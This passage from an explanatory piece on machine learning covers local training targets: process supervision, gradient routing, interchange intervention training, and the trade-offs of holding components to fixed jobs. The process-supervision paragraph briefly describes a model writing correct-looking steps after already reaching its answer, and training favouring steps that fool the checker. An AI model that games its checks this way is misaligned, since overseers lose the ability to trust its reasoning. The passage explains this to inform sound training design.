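A chain of reasoning can have local targets as well. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising the process by which a system reaches an answer, rather than only the outcome. With policy-gradient training, this means replacing the single return with a separate reward rₖ for each step:

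new θ = θ + η · Σₖ rₖ · ∇ log π(stepₖ | question and earlier steps)

In the pencil question, rewarding the answer reinforced two mistakes that happened to cancel out. If a checker instead gives each correct step a reward of 1 and each incorrect step 0, neither mistake is rewarded.

Rewarding correct reasoning steps trains a model to write correct steps, but it doesn't train the model to use them in reaching its answer. A model that works out the answer while reading the question could write a correct calculation afterwards and receive full reward. To find out whether the answer depends on the steps, researchers still have to cut the chain of steps short or change it. Training will also favour steps that the checker accepts, whether or not they are correct.

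### Deciding where a function is learned

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, controls which parameters learn from which examples. The designers multiply each parameter's gradient by a mask:

new θᵢ = θᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · ∂L/∂θᵢ

If mᵢ(x) is 0, example x doesn't change parameter i, although the parameter still takes part in computing the output.

Masking the thermometer's gradient would keep it from becoming inaccurate when it trains together with a faulty component. Training would then have to remove the whole 3-degree error from the faulty component. But the designers have to know which component is faulty. If they mask the faulty component's gradient by mistake, the thermometer ends up 3 degrees too low.

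A mask restricts learning to chosen parameters but doesn't specify what they should compute. In interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, the designers also specify a computation by writing a simple program for the task and matching one of its variables to a component of the network. During training, they run the network on one input, copy the component's output into a run on a second input, and train the network to give the answer the program would give if the matching variable were swapped in the same way.

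For example, suppose a network has to add three numbers, a, b and c. The first component is supposed to compute a + b, and the second to add c, but both components can see b:

z = a + u · b

output = z + v · b + c

The answer is right whenever u + v = 1, so ordinary training might settle on u = 0 and v = 1. In that case the first component only passes on a, and the second does all the adding.

Now suppose the network runs on 1, 2 and 3, but the first component's output is replaced by its output from a run on 4, 5 and 6. In the designers' program, the replacement value is 4 + 5 = 9 and the answer is 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the replacement value is 4 and the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Training changes u and v to reduce this error. Over many different swaps, the error is always zero only if u = 1 and v = 0, which is the intended division of labour.

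Interchange training would not correct the doubler and the tripler. The second weight's only input is the first weight's output, so swapping in the first weight's output for an input of 5 gives 3.35 × 1.79 × 5, or about 30, as in the designers' program. Interchange training determines what information a component carries and how the system uses it, but not the scale of the component's output. A local target of 2x for the first weight would determine the scale too.

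Designers also need a program that correctly describes the task, which they seldom have for problems hard enough to need a neural network. A partial program may be enough if they care about only one variable, such as whether a plan breaks a vase.

### The cost of holding a component to its job

Training a component on a local target requires correct answers to train it on. A world model needs no separate labeling, because the next observation is the correct answer. Labeling named objects takes more work, though Lu and colleagues produced their ball masks with a segmentation program and a small set of frames marked by hand. They point out that this method works for objects that can be located in an image, but not for rules or physical mechanisms.

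A component held to its job may also stop compensating for faults elsewhere. Suppose the designers leave the faulty component fixed at +3 degrees and add a local target for the thermometer. Its offset b now minimises:

(b + 3)² + λ · b²

The solution is b = −3 / (1 + λ). In a room at 20 degrees, the two readings are:

| Weight of the local target | Thermometer | System output |
| --- | --- | --- |
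| 0 | 17 | 20 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Task gradient blocked | 20 | 23 |

Every improvement in the thermometer's accuracy makes the system worse by the same amount. QMDP-net shows that such a drop in performance can be large in practice, since its planning algorithm reached the goal far less often with the correct model than with the learned one. DreamerV3's losses would push a model's rewards back towards the true ones, even where an error helped the planner. Repairing the planner is better, but designers must first find the fault that end-to-end training would have hidden.

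In MuZero and Dreamer, extra training targets mostly left performance unchanged or improved it. They may help because early in training they give the network much more information than the reward does. This advantage could shrink as the network gets more experience of the real task, so results from two hours of play may not hold when training lasts much longer.

A component can also lose its function if developers later remove the local target and tune the whole system on reward. How quickly this happens depends on whether changing the component increases the reward. In the two-room game, a correct prediction and a wrong one earn the same reward, so the reward gives no gradient towards the wrong one. The thermometer would start to drift at once, because changing its reading does increase the reward. After training on the answer alone, the share of correct answers with valid traces fell sharply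 in Valmeekam and colleagues' mazes with scattered walls, but hardly changed in mazes without loops.

Developers can prevent this drift by freezing the component, but a frozen world model can't learn about the new situations that an improving policy reaches. This may be why freezing the model hurt DreamerV3 and DIAMOND in Pong. Keeping the local target throughout training lets the model continue to learn, as Dreamer's does. The target's weight still has to be large enough to keep training on reward from causing drift, and developers would need to repeat the tests after each round of tuning to check this.
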